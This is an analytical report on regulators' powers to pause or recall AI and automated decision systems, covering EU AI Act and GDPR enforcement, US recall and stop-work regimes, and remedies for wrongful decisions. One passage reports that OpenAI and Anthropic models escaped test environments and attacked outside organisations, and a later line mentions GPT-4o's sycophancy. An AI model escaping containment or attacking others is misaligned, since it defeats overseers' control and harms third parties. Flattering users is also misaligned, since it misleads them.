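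| Article 93: measures against general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

An authority can already use Article 79 against an employer that uses AI to infer its workers' emotions, which Article 5 generally prohibits. The authority cannot yet use Article 79 against benefits software merely because the developer trained it on poor data.

If an operator starts using a high-risk system before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only once someone significantly changes its design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that installed its software in 2026 could run it unchanged for almost four years before these rules applied. The exemption also gives operators a reason to avoid major repairs, because a significant change would make the rules apply sooner.

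EU member states had until August 2025 to appoint the authorities that enforce the AI Act. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had designated both types of authority that the Act requires, twelve had partly done so, and six had appointed nobody, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* names the European Data Protection Supervisor as the authority for the EU's own institutions.

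The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The amended Act lets the office order a company to keep data and documents, which could preserve evidence during an inquiry. If a national authority asks the office to look into one of these systems, it has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

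No authority had publicly reported a provisional measure under Article 79(5) by early December 2026. The Act requires an authority to notify the Commission and other authorities of such a measure but not to announce it publicly, so an unpublicized measure is possible. But a lack of cases would be expected, because the main rules have been postponed and some authorities are missing.

### General-purpose models and the planned investigations

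General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other companies build decision systems on them. The Commission regulates these models directly. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" and make the developer's promises binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

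The Commission also has a faster power that looks much more like a preliminary injunction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence must show a breach at first sight. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

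The regulation sets no maximum duration for the interim power, and the power's wording does not mention the hospitals, companies and agencies that rely on a model. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would still have to consider those organisations. A developer might argue that the Commission cannot give itself such a power through an implementing regulation, since Article 93 does not mention interim measures.

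Two incidents in summer 2026 may become the first test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

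Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

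On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced an interim measure against either company, and opening an investigation would not by itself restrict their models.

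The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The answer may depend partly on whether any of the models involved was already on the market. If the exemption applies, the Commission has little power over a dangerous model during testing, when stopping it would disrupt the fewest users.

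The AI Office also has a small staff for this kind of technical work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Temporary limits and bans under the GDPR

Most systems that make decisions about people need personal data. Under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, a data protection authority can temporarily or permanently limit the use of this data, or ban it completely. This power applies whether or not the system is high-risk or uses AI. It is the more practical option in 2026 because the GDPR has applied since May 2018 and every member state has an authority to enforce it.

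Article 58 does not say how strong the evidence must be or how long a temporary limit may last. National procedural law fills some gaps, such as whether the authority must hear the operator first. Ignoring an order can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The authority has to identify a problem with the data or their use, such as inaccurate data, the lack of a legal basis for using them, or a failure to tell people how their data would be used. Article 22 also restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that software makes alone.

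How quickly a data protection authority can act also depends on where the company is based. If the company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally leads the case and consults the others, which can take years. Under Article 66, another authority can act immediately in its own country in exceptional circumstances, for up to three months, if it sees an urgent need to protect people. It must explain its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. It can then ask the board for an urgent binding decision, which the board must make within two weeks.

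Two cases involving Meta show how the three months can end. In May 2021, Hamburg's authority banned the company, then called Facebook, from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The board decided in July that the case did not justify urgent final measures, so Hamburg's ban expired. In July 2023, Norway's authority ordered Meta to stop targeting advertisements at people in Norway based on their behaviour, unless they had consented. Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. The ban began on 4 August, backed by fines of 1 million kroner a day, and an Oslo court refused Meta's request to block it. In October, the board extended the ban across the European Economic Area.

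The expiry date protects a company from an authority that acts first and never finishes its inquiry, but it can also end a justified limit before the evidence is ready. A national authority that expects to need more than three months should therefore start preparing its request to the board on the first day.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's authority did not need Article 66 to act against ChatGPT in March 2023, because OpenAI then had no establishment in the EU and there was no lead authority to wait for. It issued its order on 30 March, ten days after the data breach. The breach was only one of its concerns:

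- OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected.
- It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

On 11 April, the authority set out what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month for the limit to be lifted. The company had to explain how it used data, state a valid legal basis for training, and let people object to their data being used this way. It also had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible, and ask users in Italy for their age. It had until September to introduce stronger age checks. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks.

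This sequence suits an interim measure well. The authority stopped the service on limited evidence and soon published a list of repairs, most of which OpenAI could make alone. It let the service return before the harder work was done. The list required a way for people to report errors, but this did not solve the problem of false answers, because some people never discover what a chatbot says about them.

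The full investigation took much longer. In December 2024, the authority announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court. If the authority had waited for its final decision before acting, ChatGPT would have run for about another 19 months without the required changes.

The order against the Chinese company DeepSeek came even faster. On 28 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, the authority asked what personal data the company collected, where it got them, why it used them, and whether it stored them in China. The two companies behind the service had 20 days to reply. They answered almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this answer completely inadequate, and on 30 January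 it ordered an immediate limit on processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people could still reach the chatbot through its website after the order. OpenAI had cooperated because it wanted to return to the market. A company that denies the regulator's authority and has no office or assets in the EU is much harder to compel. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, so that they would have to consider removing it from their app stores.

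### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Both Italian orders concerned chatbots. Austria's dispute over a system for profiling unemployed people is closer to the earlier cases about public decision systems, and it shows what can happen when the operator contests the order.

The public employment service, known as AMS, planned to use software called AMAS to predict each job seeker's chances of finding work. The software sorted people into three groups:

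- High: at least a 66% chance of three months' work within the next seven months.
- Low: less than a 25% chance of six months' work within the next two years.
- Medium: everyone else.

Each group had access to different support and funding, according to PPC Land. Critics objected that a published version of the model lowered the scores of women, older people and people with health problems. Defenders replied that the model reflected real disadvantages in the labour market and that advisers could correct the result. Both points can be true, and an accurate prediction of disadvantage may justify more help or less, depending on how the agency treats each group.

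AMS planned to introduce the software nationwide at the start of 2021, but the data protection authority banned it on 19 August 2020. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the authority found that AMS lacked a legal basis and that the system amounted to prohibited profiling.

AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December. AMS could have started using the software nationwide the following spring, according to netzpolitik.org's *Automated Decisionmaking*. But the data protection authority appealed, and AMS did not launch the software.

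In December 2023, Austria's highest administrative court overturned the annulment and sent the case back. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Austrian dispute therefore depended on how much advisers would rely on the software, not only on who formally made the decision.

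The Federal Administrative Court then ruled for AMS again. It found that advisers would interview each job seeker before assessing their chances, were trained to make their own assessment, and had explicit authority to change the score. Because of this human involvement, the system did not make prohibited automated decisions, according to Eurofound. The ruling annulled the 2020 ban after more than five years, but AMS had already had to delete all the project's data and had abandoned the software, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

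The ban turned out to be legally unwarranted. The ruling does not show that the predictions were accurate or fair, because the court was deciding whether AMS could lawfully use the software. The court also made findings about the advisers' training and powers, but only a record of real decisions could show how often advisers would overrule a score under time pressure.

The ban did not take an existing service away from job seekers, because advisers could continue to assess them without the software. AMS lost its investment and the chance to find out whether the predictions helped it spend money better. The ban also prevented harm if the software would have moved help away from people who needed it, but nobody can now measure that harm or any improvement in spending.

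AMS had less control over ending its ban than OpenAI had. OpenAI could rewrite its notices and add an age check. AMS needed either a law giving it a clearer legal basis, which it could not pass itself, or a win in court, where each side appealed in turn. After the first annulment, the outcome was still too uncertain for AMS to launch a national system that a higher court might soon stop again. Suspensive effect, which German law gives to many objections, would not have removed that uncertainty either.

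The deletion made a contested order irreversible. Authorities can reduce this risk by banning use of the data while letting the operator keep a locked copy until the appeals end. Keeping unemployed people's records for five years also risks their privacy, so the operator should keep only what a later test would need and give an independent body control over access. In the Austrian case, a preserved model and a limited set of test records might have let researchers check the predictions against what later happened to the job seekers.

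## Using stop-work orders and recalls

American safety regulators have long been able to stop something dangerous before an investigation ends. A mine inspector can order people out on the spot, while a factory inspector needs a judge's order. The makers of medical devices and cars mostly recall their own products, and recall rules already apply to some AI systems, such as diagnostic software and driverless cars. The mine and factory rules were not written for AI decision systems, but they show that how quickly work can be stopped depends on who has the power to stop it.

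### Mine inspectors and factory inspectors

Under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must order people out of the affected part of the mine. The inspector describes the danger and the area in writing. Except for a few people whom the Act exempts, nobody may return until an inspector decides that the danger and its causes are gone.

The mine's operator has 30 days to contest the order before an independent commission, which must promptly offer a hearing. The order stays in force in the meantime, because neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief from it.

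The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other workplaces, has no such power. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* tells inspectors to look into a report of imminent danger the same day if possible, and by the next day at the latest. If they find one, they proceed in steps:

1. The inspector asks the employer to remove the workers and fix the hazard. If the employer does both without unreasonable delay, OSHA does not go to court over the danger.
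2. If the employer refuses, the inspector gets permission from the local OSHA director to post a notice of the danger, and tells workers that they may refuse to work there.
3. The local director and the regional head decide whether to involve the department's lawyers.
4. The lawyers ask a federal court for a restraining order.

| | Mine inspector | OSHA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm is reasonably likely before anyone can fix the hazard | Death or serious harm is reasonably likely immediately, or before ordinary enforcement can remove the hazard |
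| Who can stop work if the employer refuses | The inspector | A federal court |
| How the employer contests it | Applies to the commission within 30 days, with work stopped meanwhile | Argues against the order in court; an order made without notice lasts at most five days |
| What workers can do | Contest the order, or a decision to narrow or end it | Sue the Labor Secretary for arbitrarily failing to go to court |

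The two triggers are almost the same, so the main difference is who decides. Each extra person in OSHA's chain may catch a mistaken order but also adds time. According to GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1990), OSHA's inspectors wanted the authority to remedy imminent dangers immediately. GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992) noted that mine inspectors and at least eight states had powers in these situations that OSHA would have lacked even under a bill then before Congress.

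The workers' right to sue, which appears in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, is meant to guard against an agency that does nothing, but it is hard to use. Workers' advocates relied on it in a complaint about COVID-19 precautions at a plant run by the food company Maid-Rite, and a district court dismissed the complaint, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

### Judging an inspector's order afterwards

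In May 2013, inspector Bryan Chaix tested the brakes of a scraper, a large earth-moving vehicle, at a sand and gravel mine in California. The scraper was carrying about 70,000 pounds and failed to stop on a steep slope. Chaix ordered it out of service as it continued towards a waste dump. A mechanic repaired the brakes on site.

The company contested the order and lost by three votes to two. In *Secretary of Labor v. Knife River Construction*, Jordan, Cohen and Nakamura asked whether the inspector had reasonably concluded that the danger was imminent from what he knew or could reasonably have known at the time. They thought he had, because he had just watched the brakes fail and knew there were more slopes and an unfinished embankment ahead.

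The two dissenters emphasized that the scraper was moving at about two miles an hour and that its driver could have stopped it by lowering the cutting tool. They also asked why Chaix had let it drive on after it stopped at the bottom of the slope. In their view, an ordinary citation for the brakes would have led to a repair just as quickly.

The commission's test separates whether the system was faulty from whether the official was right to stop it. The judge who first heard the case had treated the brake violation itself as less serious after the driver explained how the engine helped him keep control. The majority saw no contradiction, because the inspector had to decide before anyone heard that testimony. A law on interim measures for AI could use the same test. Otherwise officials would have reason to fear every false alarm, even those that were sensible at the time.

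But the commission could be generous because the order caused so little disruption, stopping one vehicle only until it was repaired. An order against a benefits system could stop thousands of payments, and an inspector could rarely identify the danger in an afternoon. The Mine Act has a slower procedure for less obvious dangers. If conditions are not an imminent danger but may become one, and existing technology cannot fix them, the inspector issues a notice. Under this procedure, the Labor Secretary can close the area only after an investigation and an opportunity for a public hearing.

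I think the authority needed to halt a decision system should depend on how much is halted and for how long. An inspector who finds that software has stopped 200 people's payments without recording any reason could block further stoppages of that kind for, say, five working days. A longer halt, or a shutdown of the whole system, would need approval from a judge or another independent body. The expiry date matters more than it does in a mine, because a mechanic can show within hours that brakes work, while an agency may need months to show that its software does.

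### How a medical device recall works

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls of medical devices, including software that reads scans or predicts illness. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* distinguishes a *removal*, which physically moves the device elsewhere, from a *correction*, which repairs, modifies or relabels it where it is. Most software repairs are therefore corrections, and a hospital may keep using a recalled program throughout.

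A typical recall goes like this:

1. The manufacturer decides to act. If the device poses a risk to health, it must report to the FDA within 10 working days of starting.
2. It writes a strategy that sets out whom to notify and how, and whether to warn the public.
3. It tells its customers what to do. It need not wait for the FDA to review the strategy.
4. The FDA puts the recall in one of three classes.
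5. The manufacturer checks whether customers received the message and acted on it.
6. It reports that it has finished, and the FDA ends the recall if it agrees that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts.

A Class I medical device recall means there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause death or serious harm. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. Class III means harm is unlikely. Of the 3,934 recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 9% were Class I, 88% Class II and 3% Class III, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025).

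Step 5, the *effectiveness check*, has five levels. The manufacturer contacts every customer at the strictest level, and more than 10%, exactly 10%, 2% or none at the others. The FDA can also run its own audits, but officials told GAO that they often skip in-person audits and do not review manufacturers' progress reports because they lack staff.

Issuing a correction when a product needs to be removed can leave people exposed for years. In 2022 the FDA warned doctors about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. Two days later the manufacturer told customers what to do if this happened, and in September the FDA classified the recall as Class I. The manufacturer did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints of problems ranging from poor breathing to brain injury and death. Operators of decision systems face the same temptation to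 correct rather than remove, because advising staff to watch for errors is much less disruptive than switching the software off.

### When the FDA can give an order

All 3,934 recalls were voluntary. Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96% of them, and the FDA formally requested only one. It has ordered just four recalls since it gained the power to do so in 1990, most recently in 1992.

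The FDA's power to halt distribution of a dangerous medical device comes from section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to FDA's *Medical Device Recall Authority*, the agency first gives the company a chance to consult it. If the agency finds that the device would more likely than not cause death or serious harm, it can order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it.

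The company can then ask for a hearing, which normally takes place within 10 working days of the order. The FDA has another 15 working days to confirm, change or cancel the order, or turn it into a mandatory recall. A contested case should take about five weeks, with the device out of use in the meantime. Under the slower European procedure for AI systems, the authority evaluates the system before restricting it.

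Posner's formula gives a threshold of roughly "more likely than not" when a false alarm and a late alarm would do equal harm, but often the harms are unequal. A hospital with no other ventilators, for example, could lose patients by giving up faulty ones. The regulation covers this separately by barring the FDA from ordering a recall from hospitals when removing the device is riskier than leaving it, unless they can immediately replace it with an equivalent. This is a sensible rule for decision systems too, because it makes the regulator examine the fallback before acting.

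The FDA may have issued few orders because companies recall products voluntarily, knowing that it could force them to. It may also be slow to use its power. During a 2022 inspection, for example, it found that a company was selling unapproved diagnostic devices. That November it asked the company to withdraw them, and the recall began nine months later, after a formal request. The figures do not show how often each explanation applies, because they leave out devices that nobody recalled.

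Ending a recall also takes a long time. The FDA aims to end one within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work. It missed this target in 74% of the recalls it had ended, even though GAO allowed it 90 working days, which is about four calendar months. Class I recalls lasted 632 working days on average, or about two and a half years. An industry group told GAO that an open recall can steer patients towards a less helpful treatment even after the manufacturer has fixed the device.

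### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for the 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 of the events.

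The study's best-known figure is that 43.4% of recalls happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route. That is a share of recall events, and one device could have several. Only about 3.4% of devices were recalled within a year, rising to about 8% after five years.

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, which does not require manufacturers to test a device prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by whether their FDA summaries reported no validation, a test on past data, or a prospective clinical trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

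This is a reason to watch unvalidated devices more closely, but it does not prove that the missing tests caused the recalls. A manufacturer may have tested a device even if the public summary doesn't include the result. Recalls also depend on whether anyone notices a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Alternatively, their products may have more users to report problems.

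The study also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so it may have missed some fixes. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

In the threshold formula, missing validation raises the starting probability of a fault, before any alarm goes off. But most unvalidated devices have never been recalled, so missing validation alone would not justify a pause. It could justify a cap on the number of hospitals that use a new device in its first year, or, as Lee and colleagues suggest, a clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. The manufacturer would then have to act to keep the device in use, and the regulator would not have to prove a fault to stop it.

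### Updates that the regulator approves in advance

AI-enabled devices often need updates, and a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. A manufacturer can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

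- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing it, including the performance it must reach
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

Officials explained in FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the manufacturer can make a change without a new application only if the plan describes it and the manufacturer follows the agreed methods and meets the agreed performance. Healthcare Dive gives the example of a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. A plan could cover retraining the monitor to raise fewer false alarms without missing more patients, but not teaching it to predict instability in advance.

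Plans can also prepare for reversals. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the update procedures cover monitoring triggers and rollback plans. Suppose the retrained monitor starts missing unstable patients in hospitals with older equipment. If the plan specifies how many missed patients are too many and which version to restore, the manufacturer can restore that version without first working out whether doing so needs a new application.

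The manufacturer would probably still have to report the rollback. Under the FDA's rules, a modification that reduces a risk to health is a correction, even if it restores an earlier version. This works well for an interim measure because the company can act first and the regulator learns about it within 10 working days.

A benefits agency could make a similar plan with its auditor before it introduces new software. The plan would name the earlier version to restore, the error rate that would trigger the change, and who can order it. The agency and auditor would then not have to negotiate these points during a crisis, when the agency has the strongest incentive to dispute them. The plan could still fail if it relies on the wrong measures. For example, users' ratings did not reveal the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

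### Recalling cars by software update

American carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and repair them free of charge. When the defect is in software, the company can often send the repair to every car over the internet. This is still legally a recall, although no car has to be taken off the road.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year. Waymo had finished installing the repair on its fleet of about 3,000 cars in November, before it filed the recall.

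The district reported further violations after the update. It had asked Waymo to stay off the roads during the hours when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. This cap would have protected the children whether or not the engineers understood the fault. A software repair works only if the engineers understand the fault, and Knight Capital's attempted rollback had the same weakness.

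Much of the work in a device recall is finding every unit, and remote updates solve that problem. NHTSA and the company can know within days that all the cars have the new version, but they also need to know whether the cars now behave differently. An effectiveness check for software should therefore count violations after the repair, and a cap should stay in place until the count is low enough.

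### Cruise and graded limits in California

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV also said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The company could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

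Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. In November it recalled 950 of them to change how the software responds after a collision. Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. A legally temporary suspension can contribute to a permanent closure, so it may cost a company much more than the revenue it loses during the pause.

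The DMV had first tried to limit the number of cars. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. This limit depended on the company's consent. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules with formal steps short of a suspension, including limits on the number of cars, where they operate, their speed and the weather they may drive in.

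Each of these limits suits a different fault. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of accidents but leaves the risk per mile unchanged. A speed or weather limit can lower the risk per mile if the fault appears mainly at high speed or in fog. Neither would have directly addressed the fault in Cruise's software, which misclassified the collision and moved the car when it should have kept it still.

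A regulator also needs reliable information to set a limit at the right level. If it believes the company has withheld evidence, it cannot tell whether a limit of 50 cars is safe enough. A full suspension is then easier to defend, and it gives the company a strong reason to hand over the missing evidence.

### When federal agencies must stop using AI

In their letter about SMART, the FAA's traffic tool, members of Congress cited memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. It gave federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI. These include the testing, impact assessment and staff training that the members mentioned, as well as continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks these safeguards.

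Here, a system must stop if a safeguard is missing, even if nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. This avoids much of the difficulty of judging evidence. An outsider cannot easily prove that a risk score is wrong, but an agency either has an impact assessment or does not. However, the agency must stop a sound system if its paperwork is incomplete, and may keep running a faulty one if its paperwork is good.

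An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget and reconsider it every year.

The first ground applies the same idea as the FDA's exception for hospitals that cannot replace a device. The second is broader, and an agency that has let its clerks go could invoke it for almost any system. The officer who decides also works for the agency that wants to keep the system running, whereas a mine operator does not get to decide whether its own tunnel is dangerous.

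SMART went into use more than five months after the deadline. If it counts as high-impact, the FAA needed the safeguards or a waiver in place from the first day, and producing the relevant document would have answered many of the lawmakers' questions.

### Where decision systems differ from recalled products

Recalls rely on the faulty product staying the same. A manufacturer can list the affected pumps by serial number, and a pump does not change between the complaint and the inspection. A decision system may have had three versions since the complaint, each with a new score threshold, so reviewers need a log of which version decided each case to identify the affected decisions.

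Decision systems are easier to recall than physical products in one respect. A manufacturer may have to trace thousands of pumps through distributors, hospitals and homes, but an agency's software usually runs in one place, so a single change can stop it for everyone. It is harder to reach the people the system has already made decisions about.

Recall notices go mainly to customers, such as hospitals, that chose the product and can stop using it. A benefits claimant did not choose the software, may not know it exists, and cannot switch to a competitor. This weakens the case for relying on voluntary recalls. A device maker that ignores a fault risks losing customers and paying damages, whereas an agency that wrongly refuses claims may save money. A recall system for public software would therefore probably have to order recalls far more often than the FDA has.

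The FDA's mandatory orders come closer to what is needed, because they must include a way to notify the individuals at risk as well as the hospitals. The effectiveness checks could also work for AI systems. If faulty software has stopped 3,000 people's payments, a 2% check would reach only 60 of them. The agency paying them already has everyone's address, so it has little excuse for not contacting all 3,000.

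## Correcting decisions already made

Stopping a system prevents new mistakes but does not correct earlier ones. In most legal systems, an agency's decision stays valid until the agency, a tribunal or a court withdraws it, and people who missed the deadline to appeal may have no right to have it withdrawn. Other software also keeps using the stored result. For example, an office may keep deducting a debt from someone's wages because the file still lists it as owed.

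Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 but did not finish reviewing the earlier findings until August 2017. When the US transplant network banned a biased kidney formula in July 2022, patients already on the waiting list kept the places the formula had given them, and correcting those places took a second policy.

### Six steps and the records they need

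| Step | Records it needs | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find everyone affected | Which version or rule decided each case | The agency helps only the people who complain |
| 2. Rank them by urgency | What each person lost, and whether the loss continues | Someone without rent money waits behind someone owed a small refund |
| 3. Restore people whose harm is continuing | Each person's position just before the decision | Staff do not know what payment or service to restore |
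| 4. Notify everyone | Current contact details and the reason for the decision | Letters go astray, or people cannot tell whether the decision was wrong |
| 5. Decide each case again by a sound method | The original facts and where they came from | People must prove what they earned or how ill they were years ago |
| 6. Compensate | Money taken, payments missed and costs that followed | People get back the debt but not the penalties, or nothing for a lost home |

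Restoring people's payments before deciding their cases again can do less harm than making them wait, even if some of the original decisions were right. Suppose software stopped the payments of 2,000 people, 30% of whom didn't qualify, and staff can decide 100 cases a week. The work takes 20 weeks, so the average person waits about 10. If payments stay off in the meantime, the 1,400 people who qualify go without about 14,000 weeks of income between them. Restoring everyone first means paying the 600 who don't qualify for a total of about 6,000 weeks.

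If only 10% of the decisions were wrong, restoring payments to everyone would prevent 2,000 weeks of lost income but add 18,000 weeks of payments to people who don't qualify. In that case, the agency should restore payments only to the people most likely to qualify or closest to losing their homes. It can estimate the share of wrong decisions by quickly checking a random sample.

The correction also has to reach every office that received the original decision, such as tax collectors and prosecutors. Even then it may be incomplete, as it was for the foreign students whose restored records still showed the earlier terminations.

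### The 2023 Medicaid reinstatements

In 2023, US states resumed checking whether people still qualified for Medicaid, after a three-year break during the pandemic. Federal rules require a state to try an automatic renewal first, using information it already has, such as wage records. The state should ask the person for more information only if the automatic renewal fails.

Many states' systems ran this check on whole households, but children can qualify for Medicaid at higher household incomes than adults (Murez, 2023, *Medicaid Reinstated for Nearly 500,000 Children and Families*). Suppose the parents earn too much for adult coverage but their daughter still qualifies. The state's wage data are enough to renew her, but a system that treats the family as one case cannot renew everyone, so it sends a form. If the form goes to an old address and nobody returns it, the daughter loses her insurance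 too.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state on 30 August, telling them to check their systems for this fault and report back. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had reported the fault, and CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the fault had affected more than 100,000 residents, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*.

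CMS also required these states to pause terminations for missing paperwork among the people affected, unless a state could ensure that no eligible person would lose coverage because of the fault. States could still remove people they had found to be ineligible, and they could continue renewals.

The correction was fast because the states already held the data showing that these people qualified, and because the instruction put the work on the states rather than the families. The count of those affected and the commitment to reinstate them came 22 days after the letter. Restoring the coverage took longer, and CMS's announcement gave no date by which everyone would have it back. Some states planned to resume their reviews in October and others later, according to HealthDay's *Medicaid reinstated for nearly 500,000 children and families* (2023).

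CMS did not say in its announcement what the pause would cost. The main expense would be coverage for people whom the states would otherwise have correctly removed. If the pause kept 100,000 such people insured for three months at $300 a month, it would cost $90 million, plus the cost of reprogramming the systems. An official weighing a similar pause would need to know the actual number of people, how long they would stay insured and the monthly cost of their coverage. A state could estimate the number of people by checking a sample of the paused cases.

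The reinstatement fixed one fault in a much larger process. At least 7.2 million people had already lost coverage that year, most for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form. Those reinstated were about 7% of that total. When CBS News asked whether states could remove them again, CMS said it could not speculate, so their coverage was still not secure.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began accusing unemployed people of fraud in October 2013. It often decided cases without any human check and imposed heavy penalties automatically. The state took money from some people's wages and tax refunds.

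In 2017 the state finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Findings reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
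| All cases reviewed | 62,784 | About 70% |

A higher and better-known figure, 93%, comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had overturned 20,965 of 22,427 computer-decided findings (Associated Press, 2017). If the final total includes all of those cases, the agency overturned about 74% of the remaining computer-decided ones. The first cases that staff reopen may not be typical, so an agency that wants an early estimate of the reversal rate should choose those cases at random.

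In most of the reversed cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone, so neither percentage measures how often the software was wrong about the money. In other reversed cases, employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed for. Robodebt's averaging caused much the same error.

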